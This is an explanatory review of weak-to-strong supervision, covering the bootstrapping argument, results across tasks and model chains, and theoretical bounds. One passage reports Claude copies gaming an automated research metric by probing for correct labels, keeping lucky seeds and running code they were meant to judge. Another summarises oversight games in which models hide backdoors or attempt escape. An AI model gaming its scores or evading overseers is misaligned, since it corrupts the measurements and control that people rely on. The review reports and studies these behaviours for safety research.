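# Whether weak-to-strong supervision can scale indefinitely, and whether capability gains still need larger models

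## What weak-to-strong supervision is, and the claim that it has no limit

In weak-to-strong supervision, a more capable AI model learns from labels or judgements supplied by a less capable one. Researchers at OpenAI introduced this experiment in December 2023 as a stand-in for a problem they expected to face later, when people would have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In most of their tests, the trained model ended up better than the model that had trained it. The improved model could then train another, and so on. If every step worked, capability could in principle keep rising without limit. The opposing view is that a model of a given size has limited capacity, so progress will keep requiring larger models and the computing power to train and run them.

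The models in this dispute are mostly large language models, which produce text a word or a piece of a word at a time. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count is the model's size. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next word across a vast body of text, most of it written by people, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Fine-tuning then trains the model to perform a task, using a narrower set of examples or rewards for good answers. These later stages, often called post-training, used to take much less computation than pretraining. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), states that they have started to match and overtake it.

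Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast from April 2025, puts the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters (the active ones) to process each word, so it can be very large without doing the full amount of arithmetic for every word.

### The three-model experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were text classification, chess puzzles and predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, on those labels, including the mistakes.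 For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, and its score is the strong ceiling. EleutherAI, a research group that ran its own versions of the experiment, specifies that the ceiling model is a second copy of the student's starting model, so the two differ only in their training labels.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

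Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has closed 12 points of the 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels scores 1. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

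PGR measures the share of a performance gap that a student closes, so it doesn't show how high the ceiling is. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a PGR of 0.97 for a student with four billion parameters. That student performed nearly as well with weak labels as it would have with correct ones. A bigger model, or one with better pretraining, might still beat it easily.

### The argument for an unlimited series

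Written out as premises, the claim that the step can repeat forever goes like this:

1. A weaker model can train a stronger one so that the student ends up better than its supervisor.
2. The improved student can then supervise the next model.
3. Nothing stops the series.

Therefore capability can rise without limit.

This argument is a reconstruction, because the best-known proposals each contain part of it but none contains all of it. Burns and colleagues come closest to the conclusion in an appendix, where they sketch a plan to align one model well enough that it can do alignment research, and from there to "bootstrap" to "arbitrarily more capable systems". They took the plan from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), in which Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever proposed to build a roughly human-level automated researcher and then "iteratively align superintelligence".

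Both texts are about alignment, which means getting a capable model to do what people intend. They assume that somebody will build the more capable model, and they discuss how to control it, not how to make models more capable. Burns and colleagues list conditions their plan depends on, including a fairly gradual rise in capability and a first research model that is only moderately superhuman. They suggest that weak supervision might have to bridge a gap of at most perhaps four orders of magnitude in effective compute.

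The repeated step is older. In *Capability amplification*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) starts from a weak question-answering system that cannot answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how much of each will dissolve in a litre, gets back 360 grams and 2 kilograms, and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. Together they have produced a better answer than the system could alone. Developers can then train a new system that does better than the old one, amplify that one in the same way, and repeat. OpenAI tried a version in which people broke larger tasks into pieces small enough for the systems trained in the previous round.

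Amplification and weak-to-strong supervision get their improvement from different sources. Christiano allows a full day of work and any number of copies of the system to improve on something that answers in a second. This extra computation makes the teacher in each round stronger than the student it trains. In OpenAI's 2023 experiment, the teacher is weaker than the student, so the improvement has to come from the student.

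*AI 2027* describes using amplification to increase capability. In its scenario, a fictional company spends far more computation than usual on a model's answers, keeps the best ones, trains a new model to reach the same results quickly, and repeats the process. This comes closer than the alignment plans do to the claim that weak-to-strong supervision has no limit. However, *AI 2027* notes that early versions of the method worked on mathematics and coding problems with clear answers, because the amplifying step often needs an independent way to tell what is correct. The fictional models overcome that restriction by becoming good at judging less clear-cut work.

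Christiano himself treated premise 3 as an open problem. He calls a system reachable if a chain of amplifications leads to it and every trained system along the way belongs to a fixed class, such as ten-layer neural networks. An obstruction divides that class into a lower and an upper part so that no amplification of a lower member is as good as any upper member. Under some simplifying assumptions, repeated amplification without training converges to a fixed point, and whatever the fixed point cannot do stays out of reach. Christiano's test case is a good textbook on general relativity written by a large number of people who have one day each and have never learned calculus, and it is hard to see how they could write it.

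In a comment under the post, the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that if an efficient improvement step were always available, one could apply it repeatedly to a network with random parameters and end up with a solution to the whole problem. Something close to this has happened in board games, absurd as it sounds. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, began with random play and, as Genewein and colleagues note, bootstrapped itself to superhuman chess, shogi and Go with a fixed design. But the rules of those games determine who has won. Without a comparable way to judge results, premise 3 needs its own argument, and the success of a single step does not provide one.

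### A series of growing models, or one model again and again

The word "next" in premise 2 is ambiguous, because the next model may be larger than the last or the same size, perhaps even a fresh copy of the same pretrained model. Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping with increasingly large models, M1 → M2 → … → Mn, in which each trained student labels data for the next.

The earlier example can be extended by assuming, for simplicity, that every step recovers 0.6 of the remaining gap. If the student at 72% labels data for a fresh copy of the same pretrained model, the ceiling is still 80%. The next student reaches 76.8% and the one after it 78.7%, and later students get closer to 80% without passing it. If the student at 72% instead supervises a larger model whose ceiling is 90%, that model reaches 82.8%. This is more than the smaller model could reach even with correct labels, but it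 requires pretraining the larger model.

The strong ceiling is only a measured score, so a student can sometimes beat it. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a chain of models that grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters ended with a higher score than a model trained on correct labels. But growing chains do not reliably help. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), every chain through intermediate sizes reached a lower peak score than a single direct step, and a higher-scoring teacher sometimes produced a worse student. The last finding is also a problem for premise 2, which assumes that a better model makes a better supervisor.

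If the claim that weak-to-strong supervision has no limit is about a series of increasingly large models, it is compatible with the view that progress needs larger models, because it assumes they will be available. The two conflict if the claim is that a model of fixed size can keep improving round after round.

### The argument that gains need larger models

The counterargument can be set out the same way, and it too is a reconstruction:

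1. Knowledge takes up room in a model's parameters.
2. A model with a fixed number of parameters has finite room.
3. So beyond some point, further gains need more parameters.
4. More parameters cost more compute, in training and in use.

Therefore capability can keep rising only as long as the supply of compute does.

Premise 2 is sound, because a finite set of numbers stored to finite precision can take only finitely many values. But that limit may be far off, and the step to premise 3 assumes that capability is mostly stored knowledge. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), doubts this. He describes a "staircase of improvement" in which each model helps produce better training data for the next, until even a model as small as GPT-2 would be strong by 2024 standards. It might lose a few points on a broad academic exam because it would not store every chemistry fact.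 Karpathy therefore accepts that facts take up room in a model, but expects reasoning to need much less. He also agrees with the counterargument that models must get larger before they can get smaller, because it takes a large model to prepare the data.

Premise 4 is true of any one design at any one time, but it weakens over the years because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Genewein and colleagues use an estimate that this compute falls by a factor of about three each year. They leave open how repeated self-improvement would end. It might stall for lack of good enough feedback, or the resources needed to continue it might grow explosively.

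A related argument places the limit in pretraining rather than in the model's capacity. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) starts from a model that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1-preview after fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples. That seems far too few to teach reasoning, so the ability must already have been there, and the paper concludes that no amount of post-training can elicit what pretraining never provided. If that is right, it counts against the claim that weak-to-strong supervision can improve a model of fixed size without limit. It lends less support to the claim that further gains need larger models, because more or better pretraining data could raise a model's ceiling without adding parameters.

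### Bringing out an ability and adding one

Much of the dispute is about whether training on weak labels brings out an ability the student already has, which is called elicitation, or adds one it lacked.

Burns and colleagues describe their method as a form of elicitation. They write that the weak supervisor need not teach new capabilities, and they think of the strong ceiling as the large model's full knowledge of the task. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the company's summary of the work, likewise describes "latent knowledge" that the supervisor only has to draw out. One of their side experiments fits this view. For the largest models, putting five solved examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the text tasks. The researchers also warn that these abilities may have been unusually easy to elicit because pretraining text contains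 so many examples of people doing such tasks.

If weak supervision only elicits abilities the student already has, premise 1 of the unlimited claim is true but far from enough to establish the claim. Each student draws on what it learned in its own pretraining, so a fixed model stops improving once all of that has been elicited. The fixed-size reading of the claim can be true only if some part of the loop adds ability.

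Elicitation and capability creation are hard to tell apart in practice, because a model that gets a problem right one time in fifty doesn't clearly have or lack the ability to solve it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines a behaviour as accessible if a model can practically produce it with a finite amount of sampling and training. Training that makes accessible behaviour more reliable is elicitation, and training that makes new behaviour accessible is capability creation. By this definition, imitation of examples and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) can each do either.

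*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a test. The experimenters took 29 school mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it, then sampled 64 answers to each from the original model. A single sample was right about 24% of the time, but the original model solved all 29 problems within 64 tries. Short training had mostly made existing successes more frequent, although the paper also reports that longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning. The number of samples matters because, with enough of them, lucky guesses start to count as latent ability and almost any gain will look like elicitation.

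*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the question has no general answer, because it depends on what the base model can already do. If a feasible amount of sampling produces complete solutions, training amplifies them. If the model has each component skill but does not combine them, it must learn to do so. If it lacks the component skills, it must acquire them first. In experiments with three small models, mastery of the components did not guarantee that reinforcement learning could teach the combination. A bootstrapping chain could therefore run well on tasks its models can already solve through sampling, and stall when it reached tasks whose component skills they had never learned.

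## What experiments with weak supervisors have found

When Burns and colleagues ran the three-model experiment in 2023, the student outperformed its supervisor for almost every combination of model sizes. The share of the gap it closed varied a lot between tasks, as did the benefit of repeating the step.

### One step on three tasks

The researchers made the language tasks by converting 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. PGR stayed above 0.2 even when the student had used many orders of magnitude more compute than its supervisor, and it was often above 0.5 for the largest students. It rose with both supervisor size and student size.

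In the chess task, the model had to write the best first move for a given position. With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero. It could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew, the opposite of the language result.

Of the three tasks, predicting which chatbot answer people prefer is the closest to real alignment work, because developers use reward models that make this prediction to train chatbots. It also gave the worst results, with PGR usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the gap in compute between supervisor and student was small.

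To partly check whether pretraining had made the language tasks too easy, the researchers had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise much better vision models pretrained without classification labels. Those students also did much better than their supervisor, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the student having seen people do the task.

### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

A student can lower its training error by reproducing its supervisor's errors. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the supervisor's labels perfectly would recover none of the performance gap (a PGR of zero), so the gains depend on the student imitating its supervisor imperfectly.

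Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy, measured against the correct answers, often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Memorising individual examples can't explain the fall, because every example was still new. The student was imitating general patterns in the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR on the language tasks by about 0.15, but finding that point requires correct labels.

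Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting other models' errors when training data is limited. This may not hold for human supervisors, because a model pretrained on human writing is likely to be very good at predicting people's errors and could imitate a human supervisor more closely than these students imitated a small model.

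Their main remedy was a confidence loss, a change to the training target that lets the student disagree with its supervisor. EleutherAI gives a simple form of it:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

Suppose α is 0.5, the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, and the student leans towards "no". The target becomes 0.3, so training now pushes the student towards its own answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. In a few cases, the student's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labels it was trained on. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training, which makes sense if it works by relying on what the student has already learned.

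Reward modelling needed a different method, in which the researchers first trained the student to write the chatbot answers without telling it which ones people preferred. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B (B stands for billions of parameters). PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where the gap in scores was large enough to measure it. Most of the attempted improvements failed. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135), and the original experiment had also found little benefit at these model sizes. Two other loss functions were no better. The group also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the large model's internal activations and used them to answer the questions directly, discard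 suspicious labels or relabel the data. All of these methods did worse than plain training overall.

EleutherAI's suggested explanation is that plain training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. This looks too strong as a general claim, because later experiments with other models and data elicited much more from the student.

Plain training can also leave the student worse than its supervisors. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that this often happened when the data differed in kind from what the supervisors had learned on. To address this, they used several supervisors and learned during training how much weight to give each.

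### Filtering the labels

*Trust Functions* treats the problem as choosing which labels to believe. A small network uses the supervisor's internal state as it finishes an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained this network on a dataset with known answers, applied it to other datasets in the same format, and kept only the labels it rated highest.

On multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, with Qwen3-0.6B as supervisor and Qwen3-14B as student, the scores were:

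| | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 52.6 |
| Student before training | 79.4 |
| Student, unfiltered weak labels | 86.0 |
| Student, filtered weak labels | 87.1 |
| Student, correct labels | 87.0 |

These figures show a weakness in PGR. By the usual formula, the student would score 0.78 before any training, because it starts out much better than its supervisor, and 0.97 after training on unfiltered labels. *Trust Functions* instead measures improvement from the student's untrained score. By that measure, the unfiltered labels recovered 87% of the available improvement and the filtered ones 101%. The filter made a much bigger difference in another model family, where it raised recovery from 12% to 96% for a 13B student taught by a 1B supervisor.

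The filter has to be trained on correct labels, but these don't have to be for the questions the student is training on. It also worked poorly when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

### An automated search for better methods

The highest published PGR on chat preferences comes from an experiment in which AI models did the research. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. The copies worked for a total of 800 hours,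 which cost about $18,000.

Many of the methods they found use information inside the student. One of them, with a PGR of 0.78, has the untrained student compare the two chatbot answers, using several prompts and both orders. It uses the pattern of agreement to estimate how often the supervisor errs on each kind of example, then combines the student's and supervisor's judgments by Bayes' rule into corrected labels. The student trains on these labels, its new predictions improve the estimates, and the cycle repeats once. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, rewards the student for giving the same confident verdict when the two answers are swapped.

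The researchers then took two of the methods to new tasks, adjusting settings but not changing the methods. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematics answers and 0.47 at judging code, which was still about double the human-tuned methods' score. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgements, which were much weaker for code.

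A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, gave an improvement of half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic says the trial tested the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it tested the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. If Wen and colleagues are right, the top-scoring method has had no published test at production scale. The trial failed because Sonnet 4's preferences between answers, measured by a single forced choice between A and B, were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences badly, and they did not try having the model reason before choosing.

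The 0.97 should also be discounted somewhat because the Claude copies could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR each time. Some abused this by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others kept whichever random seed scored best, or ran the code they were supposed to judge. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified such entries. But even honest use of the scores lets correct answers guide the choice of method, although the student never trains on them. Nobody would have such a score in the situation this research is meant to prepare for. The results on mathematics and code are therefore better evidence than the 0.97.

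### Passing on what the supervisor learned

Several groups in 2026 worked with on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own answers and the supervisor scores each word by how likely it would have been to generate the same one. This gives the student detailed feedback on those answers, but still trains it to resemble a weaker model.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary distillation from a weaker supervisor can make a stronger student worse. The supervisor was a 1.5B model that reinforcement learning had raised to 51.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The 7B student scored 56.7% before distillation and about 50% afterwards.

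They then tried passing on only what reinforcement learning had changed in the supervisor. For a question x and an answer y, this change is

Δ(y|x) = log P_after(y|x) − log P_before(y|x)

where the two probabilities come from the supervisor after and before its reinforcement learning. Δ is positive for answers that the training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. Subtracting the earlier model removes the preferences the small model had all along. Used as a reward, Δ took the same 7B student from 56.7% to 63.1%, and took a 4B student that was far ahead of the supervisor from 72.5% to 77.6%. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports similar success in mathematics and coding with 4B supervisors and an 8B student.

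So a supervisor can help a student that is better than it is. But it passes on what it learned from training in which a program checked final answers against known solutions. The small model stores that signal using little compute. In the most striking case, Feng and colleagues used eight graphics processors for about four hours. Another group, which ran reinforcement learning on the student itself, had used 32 processors for at least a week to get a comparable result.

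Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, reduce the supervisor's role further. Their student learns by reinforcement learning from a verifier, a procedure that checks answers. At each word, the method takes the update that the verifier calls for and enlarges the part of it that lies along the direction in which the supervisor changed during its own training:

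new update = g + λ(d·g)d

Here g is the verifier's update, d is the supervisor's direction (a vector of length one) and λ is at least zero. If g is zero, the new update is also zero, so the supervisor cannot set a separate goal for the student and can only affect how quickly it learns what the verifier rewards. With a 4B supervisor, an 8B student reached the supervisor's level in 33% to 67% fewer updates than with reinforcement learning alone and then kept improving, while ordinary distillation levelled off after the initial transfer.

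### Chains of growing models

Burns and colleagues tested their bootstrapping chain on chess puzzles, with two intermediate models between the weakest supervisor and the largest student. When the weakest model supervised the largest one directly, accuracy levelled off as the gap between them widened, but with the chain it kept rising, and the largest students gained most. In preliminary tests on the other tasks, chains improved results only slightly in language and not at all in reward modelling.

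Whether intermediate models help depends on how PGR changes with the size of the gap between supervisor and student. Suppose a supervisor scores 20% and three increasingly large students have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If each step recovers 50% of the gap, the students reach 30%, 45% and 62.5%. Training the largest student directly from the first supervisor would have to recover about 71% of the gap to match that. In chess, PGR was far lower than that across wide gaps but reasonably high across narrow ones, so intermediate models improved the result. On language tasks and in reward modelling, PGR was about as high across wide gaps as across narrow ones, or higher, so intermediate models helped little.

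Two projects in 2026 ran longer chains. *Trust Functions* also used chess puzzles and went from a 0.6B model to a 14B one, with and without its filter. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* used school and competition mathematics. It applied reinforcement learning only to a 0.5B model, and each larger model, up to 14B, learned from the one before it. It ran the chain with both ordinary distillation and a version that passes on only the supervisor's change. The table gives the accuracy of the final 14B model in each case.

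| Experiment | Direct from smallest (%) | Through the chain (%) | Without weak supervision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust Functions*, unfiltered | 38.1 | 39.1 | 40.0 (correct labels) |
| *Trust Functions*, filtered | 44.1 | 48.2 | 40.0 (correct labels) |
| *Scaling Properties*, ordinary distillation | 77.7 | 76.8 | about 87 (reinforcement learning) |
| *Scaling Properties*, change only | 79.9 | 79.4 | about 87 (reinforcement learning) |

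Three of the four rows fit the explanation from 2023. In the mathematics experiment with ordinary distillation, the scores imply a PGR of about 0.64 when the 0.5B model taught a 3B student directly and about 0.8 when it taught the 14B student directly. PGR rose with the size gap, so a chain of smaller steps had no drop in PGR to fix. In the new chess experiment, unfiltered labels gave a PGR of about 0.94 for both the 1.7B and the 14B student, with a dip in between, and the unfiltered chain gained one point. The losses in mathematics are small, but they appeared in all eight chains the researchers ran.

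The mathematics chain also shows that a model with a higher score can be a less effective supervisor. After learning from the 0.5B model, the 1.5B model scored 53.0%, compared with its supervisor's 39.8%. Yet a 3B student reached only 60.4% when it learned from the 1.5B model, and 61.4% when it learned from the 0.5B one. The 1.5B model had not gone through reinforcement learning itself, so it could pass on only what it had learned about that training from the 0.5B model. A 1.5B model that had gone through reinforcement learning was a much better supervisor, and a 7B student reached 77.5% with it, compared with 72.7% when the 0.5B model was the supervisor.

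Score alone is a poor guide to how well a model supervises, even among models that have had reinforcement learning themselves, and at equal scores the smaller supervisor tends to teach better. A 7B student reached 73.8% when supervised by a 3B model taken partway through its training, which scored 66.0%. The student did better with the finished 1.5B model as supervisor, although that model scored only 63.6%.

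The filtered chess chain is the exception. Direct supervision already beat training on correct labels, and the chain's advantage over direct supervision grew from 1.5 points at 4B to 2.1 at 8B and 4.1 at 14B. This is the best evidence so far that gains can accumulate along a chain.

However, part of its lead over correct labels comes from a difference in training puzzles. The model trained on correct labels saw randomly chosen puzzles, while the filter chose the other models' puzzles. When the researchers kept the filter's puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the direct 14B student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the supervisor's moves. So most of the direct student's advantage over correct labels came from the choice of puzzles. The chain also didn't rely on weak supervision alone, because the filters learned from correctly labelled puzzles. The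 experiment ended at 14B, so it doesn't show whether the gains would have continued.

### Repeating the step without a larger model

Testing the claim that a model of fixed size can keep improving requires a different experiment, in which the student supervises a fresh copy of itself. The earlier numerical example assumed that each round of this would recover 0.6 of the remaining gap, but plain relabelling has not come close to that in practice.

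EleutherAI twice relabelled the training data with the student's labels and trained a fresh copy of the model on them, but performance did not consistently improve. The group had good reason to expect some gain. Once the student is better than its supervisor, its labels contain fewer errors, and a fresh copy that imitated them perfectly would do no worse than the first student.

Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, got a worse result. They tested models of 0.5B to 7B parameters on eight skills, including arithmetic, planning and logical reasoning. In a single step, students beat their supervisors as usual, and larger, better supervisors produced better students. But when a trained student relabelled the data and a second version of the same model learned from the new labels, the second version answered fewer questions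 correctly than the first.

Training the student on its own labels worked less well than training it on the weak supervisor's, even though the student's labels were more accurate. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. The student's labels mostly repeat its existing answers, so training on them makes it more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. The weak supervisor makes more mistakes, but some of its correct labels give the student new information. Mixing the two sets of labels gave results in between.

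These tests were short and used small models, with no check on the labels from outside the loop. They count against the simplest version of the claim, that a model improves round after round just by training on its own answers.

### Overseeing a stronger system in several steps

If a chain is meant to keep AI systems under control, every model in it also has to be trustworthy, because a model that escaped proper supervision would go on to supervise the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how likely supervision is to succeed at every step of such a chain. They set up games between an overseer (the Guard) and an opponent that tries to get past it (Houdini), and had many language models play both roles.

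There were four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In debate, a judge hears two models argue opposite sides of a question. In the third game, the Guard looks for a backdoor that Houdini has hidden in a computer program, and in the fourth, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company. The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where the Guard's chance of winning is

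p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

with G and H as the ratings of Guard and Houdini at that game. Equal ratings give an even chance, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

They then compared skill at each game with general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the backdoor game, general ability helped the attacker more than the Guard. More capable attackers wrote working backdoors more often, though they were no better at hiding them.

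The researchers assume that every step in a chain has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 60% of the time. Dividing a wide gap into more steps makes each one easier but adds another chance to fail. Which effect is larger depends on whether Guard or Houdini has the advantage when their general capabilities are equal.

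Suppose the target system is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that the game gives Guards a 400-point advantage. A chain of one step then succeeds 9% of the time, two steps 25%, four steps 33% and eight steps 27%. Adding steps helps here, but even the best chain fails about two times in three. If the game gives neither side an advantage, extra steps only lower the chance of success. Across a 400-point gap, that chance is 9% with one step and 6% with two.

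With the ratings they had measured, and the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues calculated these chances of success for a system 400 points above the first Guard:

| Game | Chance of success (%) |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 |
| Mafia | 13.5 |
| Backdoor code | 10.0 |
| Escape simulation | 9.4 |

The chances generally fall further as the target becomes more capable. Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the rest, but barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random.

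These figures are about control and set no limit on capability, since a chain could keep producing more capable models after oversight had failed. They were calculated for whole chains from games that tested one step at a time, with models that had been told to play the villain. The calculations also treat the steps as independent, although what happens at one step could make errors at the next more or less likely.

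## Why a student can outdo its teacher, and how far the proofs let it go

With enough training on enough data, a student should end up as an exact copy of its supervisor, errors included, and so gain nothing. There are three main explanations for why students improve anyway. The student may be unable to express the supervisor's errors, it may stop training before it has learned them, or it may start with knowledge from pretraining that the supervisor lacks. Most of the proofs concern the first two. (The theoretical papers usually call the weak supervisor the teacher.)

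### Errors the student cannot express

Suppose the right answers lie on a straight line, the supervisor's labels scatter around that line, and the student can only fit straight lines. The student's best fit averages out much of the scatter, so it is closer to the right answers than the labels were.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into an inequality:

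student's loss ≤ supervisor's loss − misfit

Loss here is the average squared difference from the right answers, and misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's loss is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's loss is at most 0.18.

The inequality requires that the right answer be among the functions the student can learn. The set of those functions must also be convex, meaning that it contains every blend of any two of its members. Training then amounts to moving from the supervisor's labels to the nearest point in the set. Because the set is convex, that point is closer than the labels were to everything in the set, including the right answer.

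Researchers can measure misfit without correct labels, which makes the result attractive for supervising systems that no one can grade. But misfit helps only when those conditions hold. A student that disagreed with its supervisor at random would have a large misfit and learn nothing useful, and someone without correct labels could not easily tell this student from one that had improved.

The inequality also suggests why repeating the step with a fresh copy of the same model doesn't help. The second student is identical to the first, so it can by definition express the first student's labels and fit them perfectly. Its misfit is then zero, and it gains nothing. This agrees with EleutherAI's finding that relabelling its data didn't consistently improve results, but it doesn't explain why Zhou and colleagues saw performance get worse.

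### Stopping before the noise arrives

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, studied students with no pretraining to see whether a difference in size alone could produce the effect. They used random-feature networks, which have two layers. The bottom layer's weights are random and never change, and training adjusts only how much each unit in that layer contributes to the output.

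The supervisor has few units and trains on unlimited correct labels, so its small size is its only source of error. The student has far more units (infinitely many in most of the proofs). It starts with an output of zero and trains on unlimited data labelled by the supervisor.

In the simplest version, the right answer depends only on a few directions in the input, and inputs vary a lot along those directions. Each of the supervisor's random units mixes all the directions together, so when the supervisor combines its units to approximate the right answer, it picks up some dependence on directions that don't matter, which is the noise the student needs to avoid.

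A very wide student learns each direction separately and at its own speed. After training for a time t, the share of the supervisor's signal that it has copied in a given direction is

1 − e^(−λt)

where λ measures how much the student's features vary in that direction. Suppose λ is 1 for a direction that matters and 0.01 for one that contains only noise. At t = 5, the student has copied 99.3% of the useful signal and 4.9% of the noise. At t = 500, it has copied 99.3% of the noise as well. So the student improves on its supervisor if it stops in time, and the improvement disappears if it trains for too long.

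This matches the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw within a single pass through the data. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) found a similar pattern in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, where the student's features also change during training. With plenty of data, the student corrected labels early on, but further training could then make it worse.

### Why the best loss is about the square

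In this setup the student's loss can be roughly the square of the supervisor's. On a scale where a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1, a supervisor with a loss of 0.1 can produce a student with a loss of about 0.01.

The square arises because a small supervisor can't express the right signal without adding noise, so it minimises its total error by understating the signal. If its loss is L, its output is (1 − L) times the right signal, plus some noise unrelated to it. With L = 0.1, the supervisor outputs 90% of the right signal. The missing 10% contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the loss, and the noise contributes the other 0.09. A student that removes all the noise but copies the understated signal has a loss of 0.01, which is L².

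*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) works out when a student gets this far. Its networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and its data lie on a sphere in d dimensions. The paper describes the right answer using spherical harmonics, patterns on the sphere ordered by degree from smooth to rapidly varying. If the right answer has a single degree and the supervisor has enough units to learn it, the student's loss reaches the order of L². The result assumes that certain random quantities behave as if they were Gaussian, and it agrees closely with the paper's simulations.

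The student has a wide interval in which to stop, after it has learned the signal but while it has learned very little of the noise. The time needed to learn a pattern grows roughly as d to the power of its degree plus one, where d is the number of dimensions, so in 30 dimensions a degree-four pattern takes around 900 times as long as a degree-two pattern. If the student stops somewhat later, it still improves on its supervisor, but by less than the square. If it continues, it eventually learns the degrees that contain most of the supervisor's error and copies that error too.

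### Floors for one student and for a chain

Medvedev and colleagues also proved that a student can do only slightly better than the square. For a supervisor with loss L, a single student's loss is at least

(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4

For a chain of students, each supervising the next, the loss of every student is at least

(1 − √(1 − L))²

where L is still the loss of the first supervisor. The chain can be of any length.

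The PGR columns below assume that the strong ceiling has zero loss, so PGR is 1 minus the ratio of the student's loss to the first supervisor's.

| First supervisor's loss | Lowest loss, one student | Highest PGR, one student | Lowest loss, any chain | Highest PGR, any chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.646 | 0.28 | 0.468 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.191 | 0.62 | 0.086 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.0092 | 0.91 | 0.0026 | 0.97 |
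| 0.01 | 0.000099 | 0.99 | 0.000025 | 0.997 |

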